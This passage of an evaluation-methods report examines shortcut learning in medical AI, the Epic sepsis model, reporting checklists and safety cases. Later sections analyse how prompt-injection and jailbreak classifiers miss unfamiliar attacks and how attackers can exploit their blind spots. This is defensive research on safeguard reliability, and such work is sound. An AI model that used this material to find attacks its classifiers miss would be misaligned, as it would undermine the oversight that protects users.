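| Recall: fluid around the lung | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall: collapsed lung | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 NIH cases labelled as collapsed lungs. Their explanations were fluent and specific, and often described healthy, fully expanded lungs. The NIH labels are unreliable and many of the labelled cases show drains, so Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on 432 images in which radiologists had outlined the collapse. Both models again found none, even among the 144 largest collapses. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found 19 of the 432 NIH cases.

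MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average than these two models, whose overall accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had the highest overall accuracy but missed most of the collapsed lungs. Its recall for atelectasis was excellent because it flagged the condition so often, including in 68% of the X-rays without it. An evaluation therefore needs to report both recall and the false-positive rate for each finding. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so their results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

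The failures don't show that the models used a shortcut, but drains did affect the results of a follow-up experiment. Kale and Bajwa trained probes to detect collapsed lungs from the models' activations. When they kept only positive NIH images without drains, the AUC fell for every model, including from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu. Only 92 images remained, and a model had labeled the drains. On the images that radiologists had outlined, the probes for the two failing models reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, so the activations contained some information about the collapse that the models' answers did not reflect.

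### What finer labels can't reveal

Subgroup reporting works only if someone has recorded the relevant feature or thinks to look for it. The NIH collection came without drain labels, but adding them doesn't necessarily require a doctor. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two researchers without medical training labelled 3,709 images, and a detector trained on their labels had an AUC of about 0.90 when tested against a radiologist's labels. Software can also estimate missing details such as age or image quality from the image itself, as in *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), but it needs a smaller set of images with those details recorded.

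Small subgroups give imprecise results. If a network finds 80 of 200 untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 33% to 47%, but if it finds 8 of 20, the interval widens to about 22% to 61%. Checking many subgroups also creates a risk that some will look bad by chance. Among 20 independent subgroups with no real difference, an average of one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

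The check also fails if every case of the disease in the test set has the shortcut. If every collapsed lung had a drain, labelling the drains would not produce a group of untreated collapsed lungs to test. In the COVID-19 datasets with positives from one source and negatives from another, dividing the images by source makes one group all positive and the other all negative, so AUC can't be calculated for either group.

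## How common the problem is: reviews and systems in use

Most of the cases so far come from researchers who were looking for faults, so they are weak evidence of how common faults are. Reviews that count published papers give a rough idea, as do evaluations of systems that hospitals already use.

### COVID-19 models in 2020

The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues recreated were a few among hundreds. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that introduced a model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 and narrowed them down in stages:

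- 2,150 remained after they removed duplicates.
- 415 had a relevant title or abstract.
- 319 were still relevant after a full reading.
- 61 documented their methods well enough for a detailed review.

They judged that none of the 61 papers described a model fit for clinical use, although the papers on X-ray models had reported accuracies of up to 99%.

The review didn't test any of the models, and it narrowed 319 papers to 61 by checking their documentation. Of the deep-learning papers dropped at that stage, 61% didn't properly explain how their developers had chosen the final model. Some of the models in the dropped papers may have been good, but the papers didn't give enough detail to tell.

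Roberts and colleagues rated 54 of the 61 as having a high risk of bias in the choice of patients, the inputs, the diagnoses or the analysis. Sixteen used pneumonia X-rays from young children, a confounder that Ben Ahmed and colleagues deliberately avoided. The review also cites an experiment that removed the lungs from chest X-rays. A program could still identify the source collection with an AUC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

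Another recurring fault was the use of what the review calls Frankenstein datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. One combined several collections, and its makers didn't notice that one of those collections already contained another. A developer who trains on one such dataset and tests on another may be testing on images the model was trained on. In one of the 13 papers that reported an external test, the "external" dataset included both of the datasets used for training. Another 47 papers reported only held-in results.

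These numbers show how many developers gave their models an easy shortcut or failed to check for one, but not how many models relied on one.

### How often researchers test elsewhere

Estimates of how many imaging studies include a new-source test vary widely. *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019) found that only 31 of 516 diagnostic studies (6%) published between January and August 2018 included such a test. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found that 169 of 535 deep-learning studies (31%) from 2015 to 2019 did, but 60 of the 169 used public data for the test, and the share without those is 20%. Their review also included many studies that outlined organs or tumours instead of making a diagnosis.

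More recent reviews of single fields differ even more. The share was 3.3% of 61 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 27.5% of 40 in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, and 75.8% of 91 in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*. Each review selected papers by its own criteria, so these figures can't be combined into a trend. They can also make a field's testing look better than it is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counted 40 of 213 studies (18.8%). Most of the 40 had tested on another public benchmark, which could be a later edition of the one used for training, and few had tested on scans from new hospitals.

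### How often scores fall

A widely quoted figure is that 81% of radiology algorithms do worse on outside data. It comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, who compared held-in and external results for 86 algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Change on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| No fall | 16 (19%) |
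| Fall of less than 0.05 | 28 (33%) |
| Fall of 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 21 (24%) |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 (24%) |

The 81% therefore includes falls too small to matter. It is still far more than the roughly half of scores that random variation alone would lower. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger falls and found none.

Kelly and colleagues could compare the two kinds of result in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% rise to a 44% fall.

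The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* repeats the 81% figure from Yu and colleagues, but its own evidence comes from only six studies. It reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 across the four studies that gave an AUC for both datasets. It also reports consistently lower external performance, although its table shows that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, rose in two of the six studies.

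The largest fall in that review was in a detector of neck fractures, whose specificity dropped from 94% to 70% while its recall stayed about the same (85% and 86%). The new patients were older people with injuries, and the review suggests that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may have caused the drop. Even a network that had learned to detect fractures in the bone, as intended, could raise more false alarms on such patients.

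### Other causes of a fall

A change in how common the disease is can also lower a score. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% at two hospitals. If half of the patients at the first hospital have the disease, 90% of the patients it flags there will have it. If only 5% of patients at the second have the disease, 32% of those it flags will have it. Its precision is much lower at the second hospital, even though it works equally well at both and its AUC could be identical.

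Differences between scanners can be hard to rule out as a cause of errors. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (Angkurawaranon, Jitmahawong and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that identifies the cause of bleeding in the brain. Its accuracy was 79% at the Chiang Mai hospital where its developers had trained it, and 65% on 69 scans from a hospital in Bangkok. The researchers found no significant link between its errors in Bangkok and the scanner's manufacturer or the thickness of the image slices.

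However, the Bangkok scans all came from GE and Philips machines, while the training scans came from Toshiba and Siemens machines. The check only compared GE with Philips, so it could not show whether the change in manufacturers had caused the fall. With only 21 to 25 patients for each cause of bleeding, it could also have missed a real difference between those two.

### A retinal screening system that did worse in the clinic

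Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, went further and tried to divide a performance gap among four proposed causes. They trained a network to detect signs of 15 conditions in retinal photographs. Its average AUC on held-in images was 0.976. On 68 cases from a clinic, it was right about 44, or 64.7% (95% confidence interval 53% to 76%).

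The first is leakage, because they had split the data by image instead of by patient. To measure the effect, they grouped photographs that probably came from the same patient, using the pattern of blood vessels in the retina, which is unique to each person. They then trained and tested three versions of the network with each group kept in one set. The average F1 across the conditions fell from 0.931 to 0.623, but the average AUC fell only to 0.934, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have missed most of the decline.

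The second is the share of healthy patients, which was about 21% in the held-in test and 51% in the clinic. Vasilev and colleagues estimate that this could explain 8 to 12 percentage points of the gap, but their published results suggest a smaller effect. In the clinic, the network correctly classified about 57% of the healthy cases and 73% of the others. At those rates, its accuracy with 21% healthy cases would have been about 69%, less than 5 points above its actual accuracy.

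The third is a difference in cameras and image quality, but the paper is inconsistent about this. It says in one place that the clinic's cases came from the same institution and devices as the training data, and in another that some devices may have been new.

The fourth is shortcuts. The researchers noticed early on that models could use traces of the equipment, so they masked the borders and logos around each photograph. They still suspect that the network detects cataracts partly from poor image quality. They did not test this, and they accept that heat maps can't rule it out, even when they highlight plausible parts of the eye.

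Only the effect of leakage was measured directly. The effects of the four causes can't be added up to explain the gap, because the held-in results are AUC and F1 and the clinic result is accuracy. But the leakage experiment shows that much of the original F1 came from recognising patients, a problem the developers could find using only their own data.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a system in wide use is a model that uses patient records, rather than images, to estimate the risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It regularly recalculates each patient's risk.

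Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

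Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

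The sepsis model's accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from three studies of the model at 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in very sick patients. Epic's index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate did better, with an average AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

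### Did the model detect sepsis or the doctors' suspicion of it?

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and these orders go into the patient's record. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already recognised the problem. This would be a shortcut, like the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and it would work best on patients who have less need of the model because they are already being treated.

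In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after doctors had shown signs of recognising sepsis. Signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*.

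This is strong evidence that the model gave doctors at Michigan little or no early warning. The evidence about why is weaker, because fewer test results are available early in a hospital stay, and even a model that relied only on signs of illness would probably do worse then. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that they "suspect" the data encode doctors' suspicions. Deleting the orders from a record and recalculating the score would distinguish between the two explanations, much as swapping the markers on an X-ray did. Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence that the same model benefited patients when used with different workflows.

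### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. For predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At Michigan it fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

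The new version therefore depends much less on doctors having acted first, if at all. But all four systems had tuned it on their own data, so the study tested it on new patients at the same hospitals and can't show how well it works without tuning. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

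Even a model that predicts the label perfectly may alert doctors to sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* uses the standard definition, Sepsis-3, which sets the time of onset partly by when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. In the study, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that onset time.

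As of August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Failures that leave no record

Published results probably understate how often models fail on new data. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias, because nearly all the scores in their review were high and 78% of the external results were within 10% of the held-in ones. A developer whose model fails at a second hospital may not publish the result. For well-known products, failures could instead be overrepresented, since a failure at hundreds of hospitals makes a more interesting paper than a success. Good external results also need checking. Yu and colleagues warn that when a model scores higher on outside data, the cause may be leakage or an unrepresentative dataset.

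Systems in use may have no test results to publish, because hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note. Once a model is running, its alerts can also change the records that researchers later use to judge it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. At the four health systems, the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small there.

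None of these figures show what share of models learned the wrong concept. A model's score can fall on new data for reasons other than a shortcut, and a shortcut that still works on the new data may not lower the score. The reviews also counted only what developers had chosen to report. To estimate the share, researchers would have to draw a random sample of models, including unpublished ones, and test each for specific shortcuts.

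## What reporting rules ask for and which errors they would have exposed

Reporting guidelines for predictive models list what researchers should describe, so researchers can satisfy them by accurately describing a poor test. Appraisal tools help readers judge whether the work was sound.

In medicine, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item guideline for models that estimate the probability of a health condition. The statement says that it is not a tool for appraising quality. The CLAIM checklist, which Tejani and colleagues updated in 2024, has 44 items for AI in medical imaging. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

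*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging studies, 16 about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. An assessor uses the answers about testing to rate the risk of bias, meaning the risk that the reported score is systematically wrong for the target population. Another tool, QUADAS-3, covers diagnostic accuracy. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that one study may need several QUADAS-3 judgements, for example one for each test setting.

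This table summarises the parts of three of these documents that matter most for shortcuts:

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Describe them, with the number of cases in each | Describe them, with the equipment and scan settings | Were the sources appropriate and the patients representative? |
| Splits | Say how the data were divided | Say how, and whether the sets share patients | Did the researchers avoid leakage? |
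| New-source tests | Report differences between hospitals "if examined" | Describe the external data or justify having none | Did the researchers test on more than the training data? |
| Subgroups | Report results for key subgroups | Identify the groups on which the model did best and worst | No separate question |
| Shortcuts | No item | No item | No question |

The item in CLAIM closest to a shortcut test covers robustness to "various assumptions or initial conditions". Researchers could satisfy it by retraining the model with different random starting values.

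### What the medical rules would have revealed

Under one TRIPOD+AI item, researchers with several data sources should report how many people in each source had the condition. In two of the documented cases, these counts would have given a warning before anyone tested a model. They would have shown the large difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH, and that the positive and negative cases in the COVID-19 data came from entirely separate sources.

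The same numbers don't help if researchers break them down only by training and test set. After a random split of the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data, about 10% of the X-rays in each set would have the pneumonia label. CLAIM requires researchers to report the characteristics of cases in each set and each dataset, so those who treat the pooled data as one dataset might report only the 10% figure. DeGrave and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing, so that specialists can predict likely confounders.

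The rules could also have helped expose the chest drain error. TRIPOD+AI has an item on treatments patients received, and CLAIM has one on analysing a model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist first noticed the drains. But the example subgroups in both guidelines are demographic, and a breakdown by sex would not have revealed the drains.

One question in PROBAST+AI is whether the model's inputs were available when it was meant to be used. An assessor will answer yes if they think of the whole X-ray as the input, but no if they think of the drain, because an untreated patient doesn't have one. They would more easily spot the problem in the Epic sepsis model, which used antibiotics as a separate input.

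In PROBAST+AI, Moons and colleagues let an assessor rate a study without an external test as having a low risk of bias if the developers used a large dataset and some form of internal testing, and the assessor has few concerns about the patients, inputs and outcomes. The pooled pneumonia data should fail on outcomes, because Mount Sinai's labels followed a looser standard. But an assessor could miss the confounder within Mount Sinai, where inpatients and emergency patients had different machines. The assessor could object to the inverted colours of the emergency images only if the researchers had noticed and reported them.

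### Rules for other science and for language models

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Researchers who follow it name the population that the claim is about, describe the training and evaluation sources separately, and report how often each outcome occurs. They also explain why their data represent that population, which would be hard for someone who has pooled 18 public datasets of prompts and wants to make a claim about future attacks.

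REFORMS excludes research on machine-learning methods and commercial prediction, so it doesn't cover most guard models. Kapoor and colleagues argue that companies can often easily check whether their predictions come true. This is harder with a guard model, because a company that blocks a prompt may never learn what the sender intended.

Developers often publish a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, training and test results. AI companies also publish longer system cards for their main products. These documents could cover everything in a medical checklist, but developers have much more freedom over what to include. For instance, the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard teams have not published the makeup of their training data, so outsiders can't count how many of the refusals in it are labelled harmful.

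Research on language-model benchmarks has focused on construct validity, whether a test measures the concept it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines this in a review of 445 articles from leading conferences and offers a checklist for benchmark developers. According to the paper, weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the concept can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy.

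*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a claim and working out what evidence it needs. It distinguishes a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. The claim that PIGuard detects prompt injections is about a construct, so it needs more support than the claim that PIGuard catches 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, which is about a criterion.

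Two of the listed types of validity correspond closely to tests for shortcuts. External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, which a new-source test can check. Discriminant validity is whether a test can separate concepts that should be distinct, such as harmful intent and the typical form of an attack. Edited examples can check this.

Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a score that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. The pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 correctly describes how well it ranks a mixture of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how well the network recognises pneumonia.

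### Eight errors and five tests

This table compares eight documented errors with five kinds of test. "Exposed" means researchers ran such a test and it revealed at least part of the problem. "Could have" and "Would miss" are judgements about tests that nobody ran or that would have been uninformative.

| Error | Partial input | New source | Predicting the source | Edited examples | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
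| Hospital used for pneumonia | Could have | Exposed | Exposed | Could have | Exposed |
| Source used for COVID-19 | Exposed | Exposed | Could have | Exposed | Would miss |
| Chest drain used for collapsed lung | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Could have | Exposed |
| Hypothesis alone used for NLI | Exposed | Would miss | Would miss | Exposed | Exposed |
| Word overlap used for NLI | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Exposed | Could have |
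| Medical questions answered without images | Exposed | Would miss | Would miss | Exposed | Could have |
| Dataset or form used for malicious prompts | Could have | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Would miss |
| Refusal used for harmless responses | Could have | Would miss | Could have | Exposed | Would miss |

A partial-input test for X-rays can hide the lungs. One experiment did this with COVID-19 images and still got an AUC of 0.68. The same test would probably miss a model's reliance on chest drains, because hiding the lungs also hides most of the drain. A partial-input test on sentence pairs can't reveal reliance on word overlap, because neither sentence alone shows which words they share.

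Testing on data from a new source would not expose a network's reliance on the drains, because doctors at other hospitals use them too. The network might still score lower there, but the lower score alone would not identify the drains as the problem. Similarly, in NLI, the hypothesis-only classifier did almost as well on new genres as on familiar ones.

Counting the labels in each source would have been enough to expose the error in the COVID-19 data. Training a network to predict the source would have revealed nothing more, because the network would have had the same labels as a COVID-19 detector. In the refusal case, the relevant source is the language model that wrote each response. A classifier that could distinguish models with safety training from models without it would have been a warning.

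Reporting held-in scores by source exposed the problem in the pneumonia study, where the pooled AUC was well above the AUC at either hospital. It would not have exposed the problem with the malicious-prompt probe, because the probe did well on held-in prompts from datasets as different as Mosscap and Jayavibhav. Scoring by subgroup would also fail to expose the refusal shortcut if the test set, like WildGuardMix's training data, had no refusals labelled harmful, because there would be no such examples to score.

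Subgroup results could have revealed the other two errors, but only with difficulty. Word overlap is misleading in so few MultiNLI pairs that a developer would need a much larger test set. Clinicians could pick out the medical questions that need the image. GPT-5 scored lower on such questions, but they may have been harder.

New-source tests are the medical guidelines' main protection against overstated scores, but they would have missed five of these eight errors. Editing examples has the best record, with no "Would miss" in its column, partly because researchers had already begun to suspect a shortcut when they designed the edits. Researchers can run a new-source test without such a suspicion if they have data from another source.

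### A minimum report

Four results would cover most of the table and still fit on half a page:

1. The share of examples with each label, for every source.
2. A source-only baseline, which is the score of a program that knows only where each example came from.
3. The worst result on a new source, next to the average.
4. The result of at least one matched-edit test, in which an edit changes either the suspected shortcut or the right answer and leaves the other alone.

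The first two reveal the problems with pneumonia, COVID-19 and malicious prompts, and need only a spreadsheet. Suppose that source i supplies a share pᵢ of all positives and nᵢ of all negatives. The program ranks examples by the share of positives in their source, so its AUC is:

AUC = (sum of pᵢnⱼ over all pairs where source i has a higher share of positives than source j) + ½ (sum of pᵢnⱼ over all pairs with equal shares, including each source paired with itself)

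Suppose a test set combines three datasets of 1,000 prompts each, of which 100%, 50% and 0% are malicious. The first dataset supplies two thirds of the positives and the second one third, while the second supplies one third of the negatives and the third two thirds. A source-only baseline, which scores each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset and ignores its text, has an AUC of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.94. An AUC of 0.95 on these data is therefore very little evidence that a classifier can recognise an attack. A low source-only baseline doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as a chest drain in an X-ray.

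The third result is included because an average can hide a serious failure. How the test data differed from the training data also matters. Fomin describes an earlier detector, TaskTracker, whose developers left some types of attack out of training but trained and tested it within the same datasets. Official test sets have the same problem. Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.997 on those that came with six of the pooled datasets, slightly above its cross-validation score.

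The lowest score across sources needs a confidence interval because chance alone can make it low. If a model were truly 80% accurate on each of ten new sources and were tested on 100 examples from each, its lowest score would average about 74%.

Of the four results, only the fourth would have exposed the errors involving drains, word overlap and refusals. For a task with two inputs, a good edit replaces one of them, such as the premise or the image, with another that changes the right answer. A developer who doesn't yet suspect a shortcut can look for one with a partial-input baseline or by reading the model's mistakes.

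This is what the report might have looked like for two of the cases:

| Result | Pneumonia network trained on both hospitals | Malicious-prompt probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline metric | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.996 |
| Label rates by source | 34.2% and 1.2% positive | Six datasets all malicious, five all harmless, six mixed |
| Source-only baseline | AUC 0.861 | AUC about 0.97 |
| New sources | AUC 0.815 at the only one tested | Average accuracy 81.8%; 42.8% on HarmBench |
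| Matched edits | None | None |

The probe's score on HarmBench is among its worst. There are no matched-edit results for this probe, but similar probes on the same language model did badly on the edited prompts in *False Sense of Security*.

### Cost and private data

Researchers already face long checklists. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. Reporting the label rates and source-only baseline adds almost no work. Retraining with one dataset left out at a time takes little compute for a probe but could take a great deal for a large guard model. Its developers could instead test the finished model on two or three datasets they had kept out of training from the start.

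Matched edits take little human time. At the speed Gardner and colleagues reported, 300 edits would take 5 to 15 hours. If a model got 73% of them right, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, small enough to detect a large failure.

Privacy is a weaker objection because the minimum report contains counts and scores, not patient records or prompts. A hospital that can't share its X-rays can run the model itself and send back the results. Companies may not want to reveal where they got their training data. They could label the sources A, B and C, but then readers couldn't check whether a supposedly new source overlaps with an old one, as some COVID-19 datasets did. An outside auditor who knew the names could check this for them.

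### Checklists that change little

A checklist may also have little effect. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined assessments of 421 imaging studies and found that the median study reported 68% of the applicable items. Studies published after the first version of CLAIM appeared in 2020 reported more of the items than earlier ones, but reporting did not trend significantly upward after that. At least half of the papers left out the analysis of mistakes and the characteristics of patients in each set, both of which could help reveal a shortcut.

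The proportion of items reported varies by field. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* found that studies of glioma, a type of brain tumour, reported an average of only 20 out of 42 items.

A study can report most CLAIM items without having done the most important tests. The studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for detecting disease around dental implants, reported 73.3% of the items on average, and the best reported 82.5%, but none tested a model on external data. Tejani and colleagues point out that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system, since a missing external test lowers the count by the same amount as a missing funding statement.

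The totals are also imprecise. Of the 28 reviews in which several people assessed the papers, only three measured how well the assessors agreed. TRIPOD+AI had no standard scoring system until December 2025, when *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provided one.

It is harder for developers to report four required numbers without doing the work than to tick boxes on a checklist, but they could still choose an easy new source or an edit they know the model can handle. Journals and customers could reduce this risk by having developers name the sources and edits before testing, or by letting someone else choose them.

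### Tests that lose value once published

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but also lets developers train on it. A dataset is a new source only for models that have never trained on it, so a report should say whether the developers checked their training data for the test items.

Keeping test items secret prevents memorisation but doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut. For example, a text-only model came top on ReXVQA's private test set.

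Developers can also train on examples that resemble a published test. This can raise the score without removing the weakness. For example, after BERT was trained on pairs like those in HANS, it still failed on a kind of passive sentence missing from them. Evaluators could therefore publish their editing method with a few examples, and have new people write items of unannounced kinds for each evaluation. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare, so running an older, public set alongside the new one would help.

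## What such scores can support in a safety case

A company that protects a language model with a jailbreak classifier has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them.

In a safety case, developers argue that a particular system meets a safety goal in a particular setting, rather than showing that they followed fixed rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers have since written safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases for advanced AI a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

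### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common format for safety cases has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the system blocks harmful requests". Evidence is something that people can inspect, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A broad claim usually rests on several narrower ones, and the developer must also argue that these are enough to support it.

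A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would invalidate a step in the safety case. Some defeaters, such as counterexamples, contradict a claim directly. Others are reasons to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim.

Here is a very short safety case for a jailbreak classifier:

- Claim: the deployed system blocks harmful requests.
- Evidence: the classifier catches 99.5% of them in a held-in test.

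It has no argument. Feakins and colleagues found the same gap in a published template, where the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. In the classifier example, the missing step is that the classifier will catch about the same share of harmful requests in use as it did in the test. That step depends on at least three assumptions:

- The deployed classifier is the one that the developers tested, with the same threshold.
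- The system stops a request whenever the classifier flags it.
- The test result carries over to the harmful requests that people will actually send.

The developers can check the first two claims by inspecting the system. The third could be true because future requests will resemble the test prompts, or because the classifier detects harmful intent however people express it. Attackers choose what to send, so a company can't count on the resemblance. The safety case therefore depends heavily on what the classifier has learned.

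The wrong-concept defeater is a doubt about exactly that. In full:

The classifier may have learned a property other than harmful intent, such as the format or typical wording of its training datasets. The test prompts come from the same datasets, so this property coincides with harmful intent on nearly all of them, and the classifier would have scored about 99.5% whichever of the two it had learned. In use, it may miss harmful requests that lack the property and block harmless requests that have it.

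A held-in test can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Aircraft safety checks have a similar problem. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that didn't cover all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

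### Fifty misses or two thousand

The 99.5% is a real result, the held-in recall of Fomin's probe on Mosscap's password-extraction attempts. Recall fell to 79.4% when Fomin left that dataset out of training. For every 10,000 attacks, that means:

- 10,000 × (1 − 0.995) = 50 misses with Mosscap in the training data
- 10,000 × (1 − 0.794) = 2,060 misses without it

The second number is about 41 times the first. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly ±0.1 points for the first, held-in result (27,728 prompts) and ±0.8 points for the second (10,114 prompts).

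Neither figure is the miss rate to expect in use. The held-in figure applies only if every attack resembles the training data. The other comes from a probe trained without Mosscap, whereas a developer would normally train the final version on every available dataset. Both figures describe one kind of attack, collected in one way, and the attackers were not trying to evade this probe.

A rough model shows how much depends on the unknown mix of attacks. Let q be the share of attacks in use that resemble the training data, and suppose that the classifier catches 99.5% of these and a share r of the rest. Then:

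recall in use = 0.995q + r(1 − q)

This table gives the misses per 10,000 attacks for two values of r. The first is the Mosscap result and the second is the probe's 42.8% on HarmBench, also when left out of training:

| Attacks that resemble the training data | Misses if r = 79.4% | Misses if r = 42.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 251 | 617 |
| 50% | 1,055 | 2,885 |
| 0% | 2,060 | 5,720 |

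If just a tenth of the attacks are unfamiliar, the number of misses rises at least fivefold. Nobody knows q before release, and it can fall afterwards as attackers learn which prompts work.

The claim also needs to be clear about what is being counted. With a miss rate of 0.5% per prompt, someone who sends 100 harmful prompts has a 39% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the misses are independent. "Blocks harmful requests" could mean that the system stops most prompts or that it stops most attackers, and the second claim is much harder to support.

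### Two classifiers with the same blind spot

A developer may respond to these numbers by adding a second classifier. If each classifier misses 5% of attacks and the misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000, will get past both.

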